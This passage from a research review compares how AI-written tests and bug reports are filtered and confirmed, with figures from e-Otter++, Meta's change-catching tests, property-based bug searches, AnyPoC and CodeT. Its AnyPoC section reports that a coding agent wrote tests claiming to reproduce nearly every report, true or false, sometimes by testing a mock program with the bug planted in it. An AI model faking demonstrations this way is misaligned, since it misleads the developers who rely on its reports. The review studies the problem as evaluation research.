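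To pick one of the ten, e-Otter++ needs a substitute for the developers' fix. It takes five candidate fixes from Agentless, a separate AI repair system, and chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps the tests that fail on the old code and pass on at least one candidate fix. If there are none, it keeps all ten and goes straight to step 3.
2. It prefers tests in which an assertion failed, then tests that ran but failed in some other way, and last those that stopped with an error.
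3. It takes the test that runs the largest share of the lines that the candidate fixes changed.

Picking one of the ten tests at random would have given a fail-to-pass test in 44.7% of tasks. Filtering the tests with the candidate fixes before picking at random raised this to 61.8%, and the full procedure reached 63.0%. Although the candidate fixes were often wrong, filtering with them removed many tests that no reasonable repair could satisfy.

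The score fell to 42.7% on 267 issues from 2025, which were too recent to be in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the model had seen some of the older fixes during training. But the newer issues also come from 152 projects, most of them less popular, whose bug reports may be worse, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

In Ahmed and Shinnar's Java version of e-Otter++, a model chooses among six tests by reading their output on the old code. It scored 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. When some but not all of the six tests were fail-to-pass, Claude picked a fail-to-pass test 64% of the time and GPT did so 74% of the time.

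Only 4% of the tests were fail-to-pass when the system ran, without its final selection step, on 150 issues from a private IBM project. Most of these issues (84%) asked for new features, and a test can't call a new function correctly if the system has to guess the function's name. With hints that gave the names of new classes and functions, taken from the developers' changes, the rate rose to 20% overall and was 46% for the 24 bug reports. That is about the same as the rate for public bug reports (44%), but 24 reports are too few for a firm comparison.

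### Tests that never failed and tests that failed for the wrong reason

A test does not meet the fail-to-pass criterion if it passes on the old code or still fails after the fix. Only a test that fails on the old code can raise a false alarm about that code. Ahmed and colleagues separate these cases for 449 tests that GPT-4o wrote and revised, one for each task in TDD-Bench Verified.

| Result on the old code | Tests | Fail-to-pass tests | Share |
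|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| An assertion failed | 224 | 113 | 50% |
| Ran but failed in another way | 94 | 46 | 49% |
| Stopped with an error | 88 | 8 | 9% |

Of the 406 tests that failed on the old code, 167 (41%) captured the reported bug and 239 failed for the wrong reason. Another 43 tests never failed, so 282 tests missed the fail-to-pass criterion.

About half of the failed assertions were genuine, compared with only one in eleven errors. Errors usually came from the test itself, through wrong syntax or faulty set-up, for example. Even so, discarding every error would have lost eight good tests.

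Filippelli and colleagues examined why tests do not meet the fail-to-pass criterion. They ran AssertFlip and OpenHands on SWT-bench Verified, each with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and collected 435 tests that did not meet it. Two researchers labelled each test independently, and a third settled disagreements. With GPT-5-mini, 45 of AssertFlip's 263 tests (17.1%) and 182 of OpenHands' 464 (39.2%) did not meet the criterion.

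| What went wrong | AssertFlip | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical failures** | **20** | **101** |
| Wrong use of a library | 11 | 46 |
| Error in the test environment | 5 | 34 |
| Right answer expected in the wrong format | 4 | 13 |
| No test delivered | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong file path | 0 | 3 |
| **Faulty implementation of the test** | **21** | **70** |
| Assertion checks the wrong thing | 8 | 25 |
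| Wrong input, or a bad stand-in for another component | 7 | 24 |
| Steps that don't lead to the bug | 6 | 21 |
| **Misunderstood requirements** | **4** | **11** |
| Special case | 2 | 7 |
| Description of what the function does | 2 | 4 |

(For all four combinations together, the counts put 416 of 994 tests, or 42%, in the two larger groups. The paper's text gives 30.0%, which doesn't match.)

Wrong assertions and wrong formats make up 27% of AssertFlip's misses and 21% of OpenHands'. In Taherkhani and colleagues' sample of tests for single functions, the expected output was wrong in 74 of 100 invalid tests. The categories aren't identical, but the difference makes sense because a bug report often states the right result, while a test inside a large project can go wrong in many more ways before it reaches the comparison. Kusama and colleagues likewise found that agents had trouble with undocumented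 set-up requirements. Agents also sometimes lost track of the reported behaviour while revising a test.

The categories don't show whether a test failed on the old code, so the 17.1% isn't AssertFlip's false-alarm rate. A test that misuses a library will usually crash both before and after the fix, while one that never reaches the bug may pass both times. The counts do set a minimum for the share of failures that were genuine. Even if every test that missed the criterion had failed on the old code, 218 of AssertFlip's 263 failures (83%) and 282 of OpenHands' 464 (61%) would have captured the bug. AssertFlip's true share is probably close to its minimum, since the method is designed to make every test fail.

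AssertFlip's failures were more reliable partly because it delivered fewer tests, which also meant it captured fewer bugs. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With GPT-4o-mini, 28 of AssertFlip's 71 tests and 180 of OpenHands' 196 did not meet the fail-to-pass criterion. Errors in the test environment accounted for 81 of those 180 OpenHands tests.

Filippelli and colleagues then retried 11 failed attempts after adding a sentence of advice to the issue, such as to study a particular library. Seven of the new tests worked. The advice helped in all five cases with a wrong assertion or wrong input, but in only two of the six where the model had misused a library. The researchers wrote each sentence after seeing what had gone wrong, so the result shows that these mistakes are easy to correct once somebody has found them.

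### Self-written tests as a check on fixes

An AI system that can write both a fix and a reproduction test can use the test to check the fix. Mündler and colleagues tried this with SWE-agent and GPT-4, which had correctly fixed 50 of the 276 bugs in Lite, or 18%. They kept a fix only if all of the agent's own tests passed with the fix applied. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct.

The filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes, or about ten. Most of the agent's tests were wrong, and a wrong test can reject a correct fix as easily as a bad one. The 47.8% figure is also imprecise because so few fixes were left.

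The check worked because the agent's success at writing tests was largely unrelated to its success at fixing bugs. It succeeded at writing tests for 44 tasks and at fixing the bugs in 50, with only 7 tasks in common. If the two had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 8. There was therefore a fair chance that the test used to check a wrong fix didn't contain the same mistake.

Checking fixes with generated tests helps less when the repair agent is better. Ahmed and colleagues used e-Otter++ tests to filter the fixes of five leading repair agents on SWE-bench Verified. With tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of correct fixes among those that passed was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than without filtering, rising from 74.2% to 78.8% for the best agent. Filtering kept 59% to 73% of the correct fixes, far more than with SWE-agent's tests.

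The check is weaker when one agent writes the fix and the test together. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes this arrangement with OpenHands and GPT-5-mini. The percentages it reports correspond to the following counts:

| | Test is fail-to-pass | Test misses the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fix is correct | 233 | 34 |
| Fix is wrong | 80 | 86 |

Both the fix and the test were wrong in 86 tasks, compared with about 46 expected if the errors had been independent. The fix was wrong in 72% of cases when the test was wrong, compared with 26% when the test was fail-to-pass. The agent had probably misunderstood the issue once and built the misunderstanding into both. Its test would then fail on the old code and pass on its own fix, as it would if both were right.

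In the 80 tasks in the lower left, by contrast, the test captured the bug but was so lax that it passed on a wrong repair, and the agent then stopped working.

The same researchers built a system called CoHarden to reduce both problems. The agent must write a test before changing any of the project's code, so the test can't simply follow the fix. Once the agent has written a fix, CoHarden makes deliberately wrong variants of it and has the agent strengthen the test against them. CoHarden produced correct fixes for 69.4% of tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary arrangement with the same model.

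### Mistaken bug reports

Every SWT-bench task began with a report that the developers accepted and acted on, so the benchmark leaves out reports they rejected because the code was working as intended. Apart from feature requests, the code under test is always defective, and somebody has already described the defect. The 89% for Claude Opus 5 therefore measures how often its tests captured a known bug. It isn't the probability that a failing test means the code is defective, which also depends on the base rate of defects and on how often the model writes failing tests for correct code.

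Suppose a user of the corrected `lower_median` overlooks the word "lower" and complains that it returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` instead of 2.5. An AI system that treats the report as correct will write test 2, run it and see it fail. The checks in e-Otter++ might not catch the mistake. The critic would find that the failure matches the report, and a repair system given the same report could well change the function to return 2.5, so the test would pass on the candidate fix too.

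## Searching for unreported bugs: how many failures are confirmed

The bugs in SWT-bench were already known. When an AI system searches code with no reported bugs, there may be no defect to find, and there is no fix to serve as the reference version. The engineer who wrote the code, the project's maintainers or the researchers who ran the search must therefore judge each failure afterwards. The confirmation rate is the share of failures or reports that they accept as real bugs. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because some researchers count every failure and others count only those left after heavy screening.

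### Meta's tests for proposed changes

Meta has searched for bugs in this way since September 2025. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a proposed code change before it takes effect. Meta (2026) presents such tests as a way to keep up with the faster pace of code production by AI agents, since nobody has to maintain the tests afterwards.

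The system looks for tests that pass on the parent version (the code before the change) and fail on the changed version. Using the parent as a reference removes many false alarms. For example, a test for `lower_median` that is missing an import or expects the average of the two middle values fails on both versions, so the system drops it. However, the system can't find bugs that the parent already has.

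Harman and colleagues call every test that the system keeps a weak catch, and a strong catch only if the change really has a bug. Suppose the parent is the corrected `lower_median`, and an engineer tidying the code introduces a bug by deleting the line that sorts the list. Test 1, which expects 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, passes before the change and fails after it, so it is a strong catch. Suppose instead that the parent is the defective version and the engineer adds the missing sort. Test 5, which expects 1 for the same input, also passes before the change and fails after it, but it is only a weak catch because the change is a repair.

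Writing many tests for every change would cost too much, so a model trained on past changes picks out the new ones most likely to cause a severe failure. The system then uses two methods to test the previous day's risky changes overnight on spare computers.

The simpler method is called "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). It treats the change as a bug, and a language model writes tests that distinguish the changed version from its parent. The model does not infer what the engineer intended, so the method depends on later screening to remove deliberate changes.

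The other method starts from the engineer's intention:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the code and from the engineer's title and summary.
2. It describes how an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each of these risks, it makes a copy of the parent version that contains the imagined bug.
4. It writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the buggy copy.
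5. The system runs the test on the engineer's actual change and keeps it if it fails.

For the tidied `lower_median`, the model might write test 1 to check whether the engineer accidentally removed the sorting step. The engineer's real mistake may be different, but a test for a hypothetical bug often catches similar real ones.

Becker and colleagues compared these methods with older test generators that know nothing about the change.

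| Method | Tests written | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing by-products of ordinary test generation | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Tests for the parent version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Tests for the parent that must run untested code | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
| Tests for the parent aimed at artificial bugs | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Change treated as a bug | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intention and risks inferred | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
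| Total | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

The overall rate of 1% understates the rate for the two new methods, because more than half of the tests were by-products of a different task. The new methods produced 93 weak catches from 2,432 tests, or 3.8%. The method that infers the intention produced a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it wrote tests for, about twice the simpler method's 4.0%. But a method that produces more weak catches doesn't necessarily find more bugs, and Becker and colleagues don't say how many strong catches came from each method.

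### Eight confirmed bugs from 41 questions

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent chat messages to 41 engineers about weak catches in their changes. The engineers confirmed that 8 of the catches (19.5%) were bugs. (One passage in the paper gives 7, but the abstract and the percentage both fit 8.) Four of the bugs would have caused severe failures in production. Two more led to code that protects against future mistakes, and the engineers abandoned the changes that contained the last two.

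Half of the eight bugs were serious, which is a high proportion, since Becker and colleagues expect only 5% to 20% of bugs in general to be serious. Testing only the riskiest changes probably raised the proportion, but eight bugs are too few to tell by how much.

The 19.5% covers only the weak catches that the team asked engineers about. The team read the failures first and contacted an engineer only when one looked promising. In October and November they analysed 600 weak catches by hand, and Becker and colleagues describe almost all of the failures in that population as false alarms. The share of all weak catches that are real bugs must therefore be well below 19.5%, but the paper doesn't give it.

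Dividing the 8 bugs by the 231 weak catches wouldn't give the missing rate either, because the two numbers come from different sets of tests. The comparison in the table ran mainly in November, after the team had sent the last of the 41 messages. Even as a rate for screened failures, 8 out of 41 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%.

### How Meta screens the failures

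Meta uses both fixed rules and language models to sort weak catches. The rules come from the team's reading of the 600 failures, and a program called RubFake looks for them in the change, the test and the error output. These are the main signs of a false alarm:

| Sign | Why the failure probably isn't a bug |
|---|---|
| The testing software or a web server broke down | The failure has nothing to do with the change |
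| A stand-in for another component doesn't work | The model set the test up badly |
| The test requires a function to make particular calls | Correct code could do the same job differently |
| The test requires entries in one exact order | The order may not matter |
| The test refers to a name that no longer exists | The engineer probably removed it on purpose, or the test made it up |
| The code reports that a feature is "not implemented" | The engineer left a deliberate placeholder |

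Other rules identify failures that deserve attention, such as a value that switches between true and false, or a list that becomes empty although no changed line directly affects it. Another rule applies when the engineer meant only to reorganise the code, which shouldn't change any results. It would flag the tidied `lower_median`.

Three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also read the test, its error output, the change and the inferred intention. Each rates the chance of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median. Llama also answers yes or no on whether the failure is unexpected, and the system turns the probability of that answer into a second score.

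When Becker and colleagues tried these models on 600 weak catches, more than 98% of the failures that the models dismissed were false alarms. They warn against giving this figure much weight. If, say, 12 of the 600 failures were real bugs, a program that dismissed all 600 without reading them would also be right 98% of the time.

Becker and colleagues consider the saving in work more important. The models could dismiss about 70% of the 600 failures, leaving people about 180 to read. They believe that this loses no real bugs, but the 98% figure doesn't establish that. If 2% of the roughly 420 dismissed failures were real bugs, the models would have thrown away about 8, as many as the engineers confirmed.

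Becker and colleagues also compared the scores for changes that human reviewers accepted with those for changes that were sent back, abandoned or reversed. For tests from the dodgy-diff method, the rules and both model scores indicated real bugs significantly more often in the second group. For tests based on the inferred intention, only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference. The comparison is rough because engineers abandon changes for many reasons besides bugs.

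The rules and the models also agreed about as often as chance would predict. Becker and colleagues suggest that the rules and models pick up different signs of a bug, which is possible given the differences they found. But random errors in some of the scores would also lower agreement.

### Asking about the behaviour instead of the test

An engineer who hears about 41 possible bugs and finds that 33 are false alarms might start to ignore the messages. Becker and colleagues reply that false alarms take little effort to dismiss if the question is easy. In their messages, they describe how the code's behaviour has changed and ask whether the engineer expected it, so the engineer doesn't have to read a test. For the tidied `lower_median`, the message would be something like "`lower_median([3, 1, 2])` used to return 2 and now returns 1. Is that expected?"

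The engineer has just written the change and can often answer in seconds. They need to look at the test only if the new behaviour surprises them. Engineers told the team that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

This also avoids having to decide whether the AI system's expected output is right. The message compares two results that the code actually produced, and the person responsible for the change decides which one it should produce.

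An engineer can quickly tell whether an expression should have changed from true to false, but may need far more time to decide whether the order of items in a large data structure matters. Becker and colleagues therefore give a higher score to failures that are easy to dismiss, because many more false alarms per real bug are acceptable when each one takes seconds.

Their estimate of the effort covers only the engineers who received messages. Two people, and later four, also had to read through the weak catches to decide which ones to ask about. Quick answers can also be wrong. An engineer who thinks the sorting step is unnecessary might call the new result expected without checking it carefully, so some of the 33 dismissed failures could have been real bugs.

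### Searching Python packages

Outside a company, a bug report may go to a volunteer who has never heard of the sender. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to search 100 Python packages for bugs. The agent wrote tests of general properties, or rules that should hold for every valid input, and a testing tool tried many inputs to find any that broke the rules.

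When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was at fault. If it decided the test was at fault, it revised the test and tried again. It wrote a bug report only when it concluded that the bug was real. The search produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Nobody recorded how many failures the agent had discarded, so the confirmation rates apply only to its reports, not to all its failing tests.

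A model then scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. If none of the reports in the bottom 20% were valid, about 45% of all 984 reports would be valid. Only 32% of the sample were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither was an expert in all the packages, and someone judging a single AI-written bug report in an unfamiliar project is in much the same position.

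Maaz and colleagues used what they learned to write a better scoring guide. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score under the new guide, 18 (86%) were valid. That rate covers only these top-scoring reports, which were about 2% of the total.

They then reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers. One was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, where a function that should never produce negative random numbers sometimes did. Another was in a function that should split a dictionary into pieces but kept returning the first piece. The maintainers of three packages, including these two, accepted fixes.

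The report to python-dateutil, a library for handling dates, was a false alarm. The agent had assumed that Easter must fall on a Sunday and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The test correctly showed that the code broke a rule that sounded certain, but the rule didn't apply in this case.

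*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes the checking they now do before they send a report. Three paid experts review each high-priority bug, for about an hour on average. The researchers drop the bug if any of the three is uncertain, and otherwise review it again themselves. Meta can ask an engineer about a failure that has a one-in-five chance of being real, but these researchers didn't want to send volunteers reports that uncertain.

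### Bugs copied from other functions

A bug in one function may suggest where to look for others. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to PyTorch, a library for building AI models. Its system, TransFuzz, takes an old bug report, finds functions that do a similar job, and has a language model write tests for the same kind of mistake. The paper focuses mainly on silent bugs, which produce a wrong result without a crash.

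TransFuzz can copy a rule to a function where it doesn't hold. For example, an old bug broke the rule that multiplication gives the same answer in either order. TransFuzz wrote a similar test for a function that returns the remainder after division. The code was correct, but the test failed because order matters in division. A later check by another model caught this mistake.

After several such checks, 71% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported in PyTorch were real, and it found 31 that nobody had reported before. GPT-4o mini wrote the tests and GPT-4.1 mini checked them. Both are small, cheap models, so a stronger model might do better.

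Zhang and colleagues also picked 78 difficult cases by hand to compare ways of checking failures. Of these, 22 (28.2%) were real bugs. This isn't a confirmation rate, because the researchers selected the cases, and they say the set is not meant to show how well the system performs in absolute terms.

When a model judged each failure only by reading the test and its output, 31% of the failures it accepted were real bugs. With the full set of checks, 66% were, and the system also missed fewer real bugs.

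One false alarm passed every automatic check, and PyTorch's developers initially marked it as high priority. Two ways of running the same attention function, a common component of language models, gave different gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model during training. After a long discussion, the developers decided that the difference was an acceptable numerical effect of making the code faster.

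An older version of a program can also help to sort failures. Chu and colleagues describe JSONATG, a system that tests fastjson2, a Java library for reading and writing data, and runs the same tests on its predecessor, fastjson. If a test fails only on fastjson2, JSONATG treats the failure as a possible bug, which a person then reviews. Developers confirmed 47 of the 59 bugs reported this way (80%).

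### Tests for AI-written bug reports

Large searches often begin with written reports instead of tests. In *AnyPoC* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues used an AI system to search 12 large programs, including Firefox and Chromium, for code that resembled past bugs. It wrote about 2,700 reports. The researchers then used a second system, AnyPoC, to write a proof of concept for each report, meaning a script, input or other test that triggers the suspected bug.

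Three of the researchers sorted through the results and found 121 new bugs, or 4.5% of the original reports. Most of the rest were false or duplicates. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 108 of the 121 and hadn't yet decided on 13. They had rejected two further reports because the behaviour was intended. Developers therefore confirmed 98% of the reports they had decided on.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary coding agents could tell true reports from false ones. They assembled 96 true reports and 96 false ones, with half of each set from their AI system and half from human users. Each agent had to write a test that demonstrated the bug or say that it couldn't. The table shows how often the agents claimed success.

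| Agent | Tests for the 96 true reports | Of these, valid demonstrations | Tests for the 96 false reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 43 | 92 | 1.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 87 | 47 | 82 | 1.1 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 68 | 62 | 14 | 4.9 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 63 | 61 | 4 | 15.8 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the counts. Claude Code produced a test that supposedly demonstrated the bug for almost every report, whether the report was true or false, so its tests were no evidence that a report was true. Some of the tests ran a small imitation of the program, which the agent had written with the bug included, instead of the real program.

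Even when the report was true, more than half of Claude Code's tests didn't demonstrate the bug properly. But the researchers' standards were strict. They rejected tests that called a program's internal functions if a user could trigger the bug in the normal way, even though many ordinary unit tests call internal functions.

In AnyPoC, one agent checks the facts in the report, another writes and runs the test, and a third reruns the test in a fresh copy of the program without seeing the second agent's reasoning. Any of the three can stop the process. The first agent rejected a report about Wasmtime, a program for running web code, because the report relied on a rule in the Rust language's documentation that had since changed.

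Running the ordinary agent, Claude Code, a second time didn't have the same effect. Two runs cost nearly as much as one run of AnyPoC, but both gave up on only 4 of the 192 reports.

The ratios for AnyPoC are probably higher than they would be in general use. AnyPoC had already rejected the 48 false reports from the AI system once, so it was likely to reject them again. Of the 48 false reports from human users, it wrote a test for 8 with Claude Code and for 1 with Codex.

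In the first part of the search, only 48 of 1,214 reports (about 4%) were true. At that base rate, and with the ratios in the table, a test from AnyPoC would raise the chance that a report is true to 17% with Claude Code and 39% with Codex. A test from Claude Code alone would leave it at 4%.

### The estimate of 135 failing tests per bug

The review by Chu and colleagues also gives a much more pessimistic estimate, that a developer would have to look at about 135 failing tests to find one that reveals a bug. The figure comes from *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2024), in which researchers ran tests written by ten models on the buggy and fixed versions of five Java projects from Defects4J. The researchers knew about the bugs, but the models had no reports of them.

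The tests written by the best model, DeepSeek-Coder-6b, found 8 of the 163 bugs. Twelve tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one, while 1,622 failed on both, so only about one failure in 135 revealed a real bug.

Depending on the model, between 69% and 93% of the failing tests didn't build, so they never ran the code, and a developer would normally discard them without reading them. If DeepSeek-Coder-6b's share was in that range, it had about 10 to 42 remaining failures for each genuine one.

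The models were also small and are now old. In the experiment by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen on 318 Java methods, models from 2025 produced one bug-revealing test for every five to seven failures, even though they generated the tests from the buggy code alone, which makes bugs harder to find. The figure of 135 is therefore far too high an estimate for current models.

### High rates among the top-ranked reports

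Some of the highest rates come from bug reports that don't have to include a test. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) describes IssueSpecter, a tool that looks for bugs in Python code that a project's existing tests don't run. It wrote 10,467 reports, and the researchers reviewed the 130 that it ranked highest. They classed 84.6% of these as valid or worth further investigation and the rest as false alarms. Some of the reports worth investigating may turn out to be wrong, so the share of real bugs could be lower.

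Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports an even higher rate with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The model searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 security flaws that it rated as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of these flaws and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

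These findings are not failing unit tests, and some security flaws are easier to confirm. For example, nobody intends to let a stranger forge a website's certificate, whatever the specification says, whereas a developer could choose to have a function return either 0 or an error for an empty list.

### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main results in order.

| Source | What the rate counts | Screening beforehand | Confirmed |
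|---|---|---|---|
| *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* | All failing tests from the best model | None | 0.7% |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues | All AI-written reports | None | 4.5% |
| Becker and colleagues | Failures that the team asked engineers about | Rules, models and people | 19.5% |
| Maaz and colleagues | Reports in the top 80% by score | The agent's own review, then a score | 56% |
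| Zhang and colleagues | Silent bugs reported in PyTorch | Several checks by a model | 71% |
| Chu and colleagues, on JSONATG | Bugs reported to developers | Comparison with an older library, then a person | 80% |
| Maaz and colleagues | The 21 reports with the top score | As above, with a better scoring guide | 86% |
| Anthropic | Security flaws rated high or critical | The model's own rating | 91% |

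Screening accounts for much of the spread, which is clearest when comparing results from the same researchers and agent. Maaz and colleagues' rate rose from 56% to 86% when they looked only at reports with the top score. The higher rate is useful to someone who will see only those reports, but it doesn't apply to a report picked at random.

Meta's rate is low despite a lot of screening. One likely reason is that its system has to find a bug that an engineer has just introduced in one change, and most changes don't introduce a bug. A library that many people have written over many years can contain hundreds of old bugs, and an agent may report any of them. Meta could also accept a low rate because each question took little time.

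The studies also differ in who judged the failures. At Meta, the person who wrote the change said whether the behaviour was intended. Maaz and colleagues mostly had to infer the intention from documentation and code, as the agent had done. A misleading description can lead reviewers to make the same mistake as the agent, which would raise the confirmation rate. Reviewers might also reject a real bug because they don't know the package well enough.

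The standard for a confirmed bug varies too. Maaz and colleagues judged that more than two-fifths of the bugs they considered valid weren't worth reporting. Counting only the bugs worth reporting would lower their agent's rate from 56% to 32%.

The models range from a small 2024 model to Claude Mythos Preview, and stronger models presumably make fewer false reports. But no two of these searches tested different models on the same code with the same screening and judges, so the table can't show how much of the rise from 0.7% to 91% is due to better models.

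## Filtering generated tests by agreement

Sorting failures by hand, as Meta's team did, takes more time than most users of AI-written tests have. A computer can do some of the sorting by running the tests on one or more programs and keeping only the tests that agree with the programs' behaviour. Which tests it keeps depends on which programs it uses.

### Keeping only tests that pass

The simplest filter runs each new test on the current code and keeps the test if it passes. Passing tests compile, run and can go straight into a project. But a test must fail on the current code to expose a bug in it. Of the five tests for the defective `lower_median`, this filter would discard test 1, which reveals the bug, and keep only test 5, which accepts it.

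Mathews and Nagappan measured the effect on 287 faulty Python programs written by students for four exercises in an introductory course. They compared three tools. GitHub Copilot writes tests without running them. Codium's CoverAgent discards every test that fails on the current code and prompts the model to avoid similar ones in the next round. CoverUp gives the model the failure and has it repair the tests. The researchers also recorded the tests that CoverAgent and CoverUp would normally discard.

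| Result | Copilot | CoverAgent, kept | CoverAgent, discarded | CoverUp, kept | CoverUp, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the bug | 194 | 0 | 470 | 0 | 400 |
| Fails on both versions | 66 | 0 | 1,296 | 0 | 235 |
| Passes on both versions | 15 | 116 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Accepts the bug | 12 | 171 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

(The numbers for Copilot and for the kept tests add up to no more than one per program, so they evidently count whole sets of tests.)

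The filter removed every false alarm because it removed every failing test. About 60% of the test sets that CoverAgent kept accepted the bug, as did 68% of CoverUp's and 4% of Copilot's. The bug was revealed by 27% of CoverAgent's discards and 63% of CoverUp's. These shares are higher than in Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's Java experiment, presumably because the 287 programs here were short exercises for beginners. All of them were faulty, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate for correct code.

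Mathews and Nagappan also tried the tools on a real bug in SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy's Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1 for more than three years. CoverAgent and CoverUp both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### How CodeT groups programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, compared tests with a large number of newly written programs instead of the current code. They wanted to pick the best of many AI-written programs for a problem that had no human-written tests. Their method has five steps:

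1. A model reads the problem description, without any worked examples, and writes 100 programs.
2. The same model reads the description again and writes up to 500 tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest score.

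In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so they score 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks one of the pair, although the other program passes more tests.

The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent random samples, and that two wrong programs will rarely behave alike by chance. Correct programs should then form a large group, and wrong programs should form small ones. This worked for a problem that asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

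Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference version fails it but at least one generated program passes it. A toxic test is therefore bug-accepting for at least one of those programs, and it adds to the score of a wrong group. An invalid test that no program passes is harmless here because it doesn't add to any group's score.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a program picked at random was correct for 47.0% of the HumanEval problems, and CodeT raised this to 65.8%. Ten tests per problem were enough for half of that gain. On much harder contest problems, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. These models are long out of date, and the figures matter now mainly because later researchers have used CodeT as a baseline.

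### Using the winning tests to judge other code

CodeT was designed to choose programs, but the winning group also identifies a set of tests, namely those that its programs pass. Anyone can run these tests on a separate piece of code. Suppose a model reads the specification of `lower_median` and writes five programs and five tests:

| Test | Three correct programs | One program that averages | One program that doesn't sort |
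|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5 | fail | pass | fail |
| `[3, 1, 2]` gives 1 | fail | fail | pass |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The filter selects the correct programs, so it keeps the first three tests and discards the two invalid ones. If a company runs the remaining tests on its own defective `lower_median`, the first one will fail. The corrected version would pass all three.

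The model must not see the company's code while it writes the programs and tests. Otherwise it may copy the bug into both, and the faulty programs would then pass the faulty tests.

If the winning group is correct, all the remaining tests are valid, so any failure indicates a defect. If the winning group is wrong, correct code will fail every remaining test where the group's mistake changes the answer, so false alarms tend to cluster. The reliability of the remaining tests depends mostly on how likely the winning group is to be right.

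### ConVerTest

Taherkhani and colleagues adapted this approach to filter tests. In their system, ConVerTest, a model first writes tests using the voting procedure described earlier, which keeps the most common of several expected outputs.

The model also writes candidate programs. For each one, it lists questions, such as how the program handles an empty list, and answers them. If the answers reveal a problem, the model revises the program and checks it again.

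ConVerTest then runs every program on every test and groups the programs as CodeT does, but with a different score:

```
score = (tests passed) × √(programs in the group)
```

The square root limits the advantage of large groups, so four programs count for twice as much as one. The system uses one program from the winning group in place of the reference version, keeps the tests that this program passes, and discards the others.

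The table shows the effect of this last step on tests that had already gone through voting. The fourth column is the method's precision and the fifth its recall.

| Model | Tasks | Valid before | Valid after | Share of valid tests kept | Share of invalid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 76% | 91% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 72% | 86% | 95% | 40% |
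| Gemma 3.3 12B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 51% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | LBPP | 73% | 88% | 93% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini | LBPP | 77% | 84% | 96% | 61% |
| Gemma 3.3 12B | LBPP | 53% | 84% | 89% | 19% |

Filtering raised validity by 7 to 39 percentage points. (The paper also lists a gain of 39 points for Gemma on LBPP, but its own figures give 31.) The share of deliberately introduced defects that the tests caught fell by at most two points.

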